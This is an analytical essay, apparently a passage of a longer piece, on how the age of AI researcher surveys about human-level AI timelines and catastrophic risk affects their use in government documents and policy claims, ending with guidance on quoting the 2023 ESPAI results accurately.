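| Assumption | Implied 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|
| The horizon is still 24 years | 2050 |
| The target date has not moved | 2047 |
| The horizon has kept shrinking at its average percentage rate from 2016 to 2023 | 2045 |
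| The horizon has kept shrinking at its percentage rate from 2022 to 2023 | About 2035 |
| The target date has kept moving 13 years earlier every fourteen months | About 2013 |

The last row is impossible, because on that trend a survey taken in late 2025 would have put the 50% date at late 2025. The other four rows are possible and span about 15 years. The three waves don't strongly favour any one of them. The 13-year shift came in a year with several unusual events, and we can't tell from a single large change whether more will follow or whether researchers had finished adjusting.

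Evidence from outside the series can narrow this down a little. Grace and colleagues mention that the median Metaculus forecast for general AI dropped from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025. An analyst could use a frequently updated series like this to estimate how researchers' opinion moved after the last wave, much as economists use monthly figures to estimate quarterly growth before the official figure is published. Economists can check their method against decades of past quarters, but there are too few overlapping waves of AI forecasts to know how far researchers' forecasts usually move when the Metaculus median moves by eight years. Metaculus forecasters are also a different group forecasting a different milestone. Their forecasts make an earlier date more plausible than a later one, but they can't show whether a new ESPAI wave would give 2045 or 2035.

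## What the age of a survey does to its use in policy

Governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows when HLMI will arrive, and they sometimes rely on old surveys. How much a survey's age matters depends on what they want to conclude from it. A claim about how many years remain until HLMI can be wrong within a year or two, while the claim that experts disagree has held up since 2016.

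### Expert opinion in official documents

In October 2023, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 put a 50% chance of human-level AI somewhere between 2040 and 2068. Its footnotes list the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI waves, Müller and Bostrom's survey and several others, so the answers were by then between fourteen months and about twelve years old.

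GO-Science used the range cautiously, concluding that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was not inevitable and that experts were very unsure about the timing. It warned that the surveys used different questions and definitions, and that some had small samples or a risk of selection bias. It also included newer evidence from experts it had consulted between April and September 2023, who gave dates from 2025 to 2070, with some saying never.

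The range still has two weaknesses. It leaves out the FAOL answers from the same ESPAI waves, which gave dates in the 2130s and 2160s. It also includes no surveys after 2022, although the web page's update date is April 2025, more than a year after the 2023 results came out. The new HLMI date of 2047 falls inside the old range, so the range isn't wrong, but it doesn't show that the largest wave had moved towards the early end.

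Expert opinion can also reach politicians second-hand. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on AI safety on 8 January 2026 cited the GO-Science paper to explain why experts disagree about when, if ever, AI might escape human control. Peers were therefore reading about views that GO-Science had gathered in 2023, although the footnote gives the paper's date and the briefing also cites material from December 2025.

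The opening speakers in that debate, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, quoted company heads and open letters instead of surveys. Lord Fairfax, who had asked for the debate, cited the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity. Lord Goldsmith said hundreds of experts had "recently" signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction to be a global priority, although they had signed it in May 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned, also describes the signing as recent.

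In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) mention the 2023 ESPAI wave as an example of forecasting AI's capabilities, but they ran a new survey for their own results. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey lasted from October 2025 to February 2026. Their study is a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and gives their own views, not the bank's.

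| Document | Expert opinion cited | Figure | Age of that opinion | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, October 2023 | Surveys from 2011 to 2022, including two ESPAI waves | 50% by 2040–2068 | 14 months to about 12 years | Experts are very unsure whether and when AGI will arrive |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Open statement of May 2023 | "Several hundred" signatories | 20 months | Loss of control worries leading researchers and developers |
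| House of Lords Library briefing for January 2026 | GO-Science's 2023 paper | None | Over 2 years | Experts disagree about when loss of control will become a serious risk |
| Lord Goldsmith, in Parallel Parliament, January 2026 | The same open statement | "Hundreds" of experts | Over 2½ years | The government should recognise the risk and support a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable |
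| Karger and colleagues, March 2026 | ESPAI 2023, alongside their own survey | No ESPAI date in the introduction | 29 months for ESPAI, about one month for their own | Economists need forecasts of both AI's capabilities and its effects |

Five examples can't show how often officials use old surveys, but they do show that open letters also go out of date. A letter is harder to update than a survey. Nobody knows what share of the people who saw the statement declined to sign it, and nobody has asked the signatories whether they would sign again.

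Readers can also mistake a survey figure for an official one. A 2026 Moneywise article put the risk answers from the 2023 ESPAI wave next to AI scenarios from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The survey figures did not come from the bank, whose economists said there was little evidence for judging how likely the worst scenario was.

### "There are decades to prepare"

We can judge whether a conclusion is still safe by asking how far opinion would have to move to overturn it. A small shift is often enough to overturn claims about timing.

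Suppose a government needs ten years to build a retraining system for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and wants it ready by the 50% date for HLMI. If that date is 2047, the government has 21 years from December 2026 and can wait 11 years before starting. If a new survey gave 2035, the earliest of the possible dates in the previous section, the government would have nine years and would already be a year late. That 12-year change is smaller than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 waves.

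The claim was doubtful even when the 2023 answers were new. The same forecast gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, and governments prepare for many dangers that are much less likely than that. They may also need policies long before HLMI, because advanced models could be disruptive or dangerous without matching people at everything, as GO-Science pointed out in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. AI has since reached some milestones decades before the forecast dates.

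Some forecasts age more slowly because they assume a particular rate of AI progress. Karger and colleagues asked economists what would happen if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. The economists expected annual growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. If they later decide that rapid progress is twice as likely, this forecast can stay the same, so a finance ministry could keep using it and update only the probability of rapid progress.

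Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from views of how soon such AI would arrive. An economic ministry might therefore learn less than expected from a newer HLMI date.

### "Many researchers take catastrophic risk seriously"

This claim can hold even after a much larger change of opinion. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three published ESPAI waves, and 38% of respondents in 2023 gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. If that share had halved since then, it would still be 19%.

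A more exact claim goes out of date more easily. On the same question, the share was 48% in 2022, ten percentage points higher than in 2023, so an official who still says "about half" overstates the newer figure. Old figures can mislead in both directions. An official who took both the risk answer and the HLMI date from the 2022 wave would make researchers seem more worried about catastrophe than they were in 2023, and would also make them seem to expect HLMI later than they did by then.

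Newer surveys about risk use different questions. In summer 2024 the team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% named existential risk, and answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". That conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

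The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* seems to suggest the opposite. The experts it surveyed judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes within five years. But they were a different group from the ESPAI respondents, and the risks included false information and competition between developers, so the result can't replace the ESPAI figure for extinction. Neither survey contradicts the claim that many researchers take the risk seriously, and the claim is supported by a 2026 survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. We don't know whether the median answer to the ESPAI question is still 5%.

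Official language can make the same figure sound different. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale to turn probabilities into words, and GO-Science prints it with its 2023 paper. On that scale, anything up to 5% is a "remote chance" and 10% to 20% is "highly unlikely". From the same 5% figure, a minister could therefore read that AI researchers see a remote chance of extinction, while a newspaper reader learns that they take it seriously. A rise from 10% to 20% would also leave the wording unchanged, so someone reading only the words would miss it.

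### "Experts disagree widely"

This claim would become false only if researchers came to agree, and there is no sign of that. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Respondents therefore disagreed with each other, and many were also unsure themselves.

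Later surveys of other groups found similar results. Tech Brew reported that 51% of respondents in the London survey agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and 24% disagreed. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and found more disagreement within each group than between groups.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found very different views of the risk, with the least concern among experts who knew least about AI safety. Its introduction shows how much faster dates become outdated. It describes ESPAI as a survey of thousands of researchers, which is true of the 2023 wave, but gives the median expert's date as 2061, which comes from the 2016 wave of 352 respondents. The 2023 wave's date of 2047 had already been public for a year.

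The claim that experts disagree lasts partly because it is vague. One official can use it to argue for waiting until they agree, and another to argue for preparing for several possible futures. GO-Science has done the latter in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures, from slower progress to a rapid take-off, and deliberately gives no probabilities.

Scenarios also go out of date. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) warned that parts of it "may also soon become dated", and it was published only in April 2025, 15 months after the date on its cover. In the 2026 version, GO-Science turned one of the five scenarios, "AI Disappoints", into "Slow Burn", explaining that AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if progress slowed.

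### When events move before publication

Even a new survey can be slightly out of date when it appears. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts from 30 April to 16 June 2026 about how AI would affect world politics by 2035. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete. More than 80% of respondents expected countries' AI rules to remain fragmented. They were split on how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI, with 46% expecting only a few and 54% expecting dozens.

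Nearly 70% of respondents also thought that frontier AI labs would gain more political leverage from AI than any other kind of non-state actor. In June 2026, the month the survey closed, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined world leaders at the G7 summit. Brandt and Segal could therefore write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that predictions of the labs' growing power were "already coming true".

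Most respondents had probably answered before the summit, so we can't tell from the published percentages whether it changed their minds. The summit is also weak evidence for a forecast about 2035. The invitation shows that leaders wanted to hear from the labs, but they might have wanted that even if the labs were about to lose influence. The forecast wasn't very bold, since the main alternatives on the questionnaire were armed groups, civil society and criminal networks.

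CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, has two features that should help its results last. It defines frontier AI as the leading edge at any given moment, "a moving target", so better models don't make the question obsolete. It also asks how each of seven possible events would change respondents' estimates if it happened within the next three years. For example, more than 65% said that a major open-source release would spread advanced AI more widely, and more than 60% said that nationalising a leading lab would concentrate it.

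If a government nationalises a lab in 2027, readers will know which way most respondents expected this to move their estimates. People may be bad at predicting how they will change their minds, and the survey's list of events did not include a G7 summit. ESPAI could still ask similar questions, such as how respondents would change their HLMI date if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

A repeat of the CFR survey would need the same mix of ages for its results to be comparable. Among respondents aged 65 or over, 32% expected advanced AI to stay concentrated, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The older group had 95 people and the younger had 65. If a second survey swapped those group sizes, the overall share expecting concentration would rise from 46% to about 50%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

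### Should governments use these guesses at all?

Some researchers think governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts, however recent they are. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 wave, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing careful risk analysis, and that useful answers would require funding research into each risk. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He objected to "baseless speculation" about extinction that named no mechanism, and feared that it distracts from harms AI is already causing.

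In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace answers the objection that experts have no valid technical basis for such forecasts. She first argues that the survey disproved a claim people often used to make, that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. If true, this would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The survey can disprove the claim even if its forecasts are inaccurate.

Grace's second argument is that a government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is already implicitly guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. When there is no trustworthy model, she would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. She accepts that the numbers are rough, and thinks the best response is often more careful analysis rather than a policy based on the exact figures.

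Grace and Dietterich therefore both want better research into the risks, but they disagree about whether the guesses are worth having in the meantime. The House of Lords debate gives some support to Grace's view. Speakers who didn't have a survey figure still cited a number, but they took it from the head of an AI company. GO-Science had warned in 2023 that many experts who say AGI is close have a commercial interest in it.

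Dietterich's doubts are harder to dismiss, and one of Grace's own findings partly supports them. To show that people worried about AI hadn't skewed the results, she looked only at respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence against that bias, but it is also what one might expect if most answers were quick guesses.

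I therefore think the survey is good evidence that concern is widespread, but not that the chance of extinction is 5% rather than, say, 1% or 15%.

Dropping the old waves altogether would also be a mistake, even for officials who accept the criticisms, because those waves are the only record of how the answers to these questions have changed. They show how suddenly the HLMI date can move, which is the best reason to be careful with it now. They also made it possible to score the 2016 forecasts against what AI has since done. Officials can still quote the old results accurately in the past tense, as in "Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance by 2060."

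### Rewriting a policy sentence

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) shows how to quote an old survey well. It compares its own audience's average answer to an ESPAI question, 50.5%, with the original survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. It also gives the original wording, the year and the number of answers (1,321), and lists the "two-plus year gap" among the possible reasons for the difference.

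A policy paper can do the same in a few lines. An invented but typical example is "AI experts do not expect human-level AI until 2060, so the government has decades to prepare."

| What to state | What the sentence leaves out |
|---|---|
| Fieldwork date | Respondents answered in June to August 2022 |
| Population | They had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 461 of them forecast HLMI |
| Question | When could unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues without major disruption? |
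| Spread | 2060 is only the 50% date, and the same forecast gave a 10% chance by 2029 |
| Newest wave | The 2023 wave gave 2047 |

With the newest published results, the passage could read:

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Among those asked for the chance within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged widely, from 4% to 75%. Combined answers to a similar question about occupations put the 50% date at 2116. As of December 2026, these are the newest published results in the series, and researchers' views may have changed since the survey.

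The revised text omits the claim about having decades to prepare, because the survey doesn't support it. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 disagreed widely, but their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047; no newer results from that survey are available."
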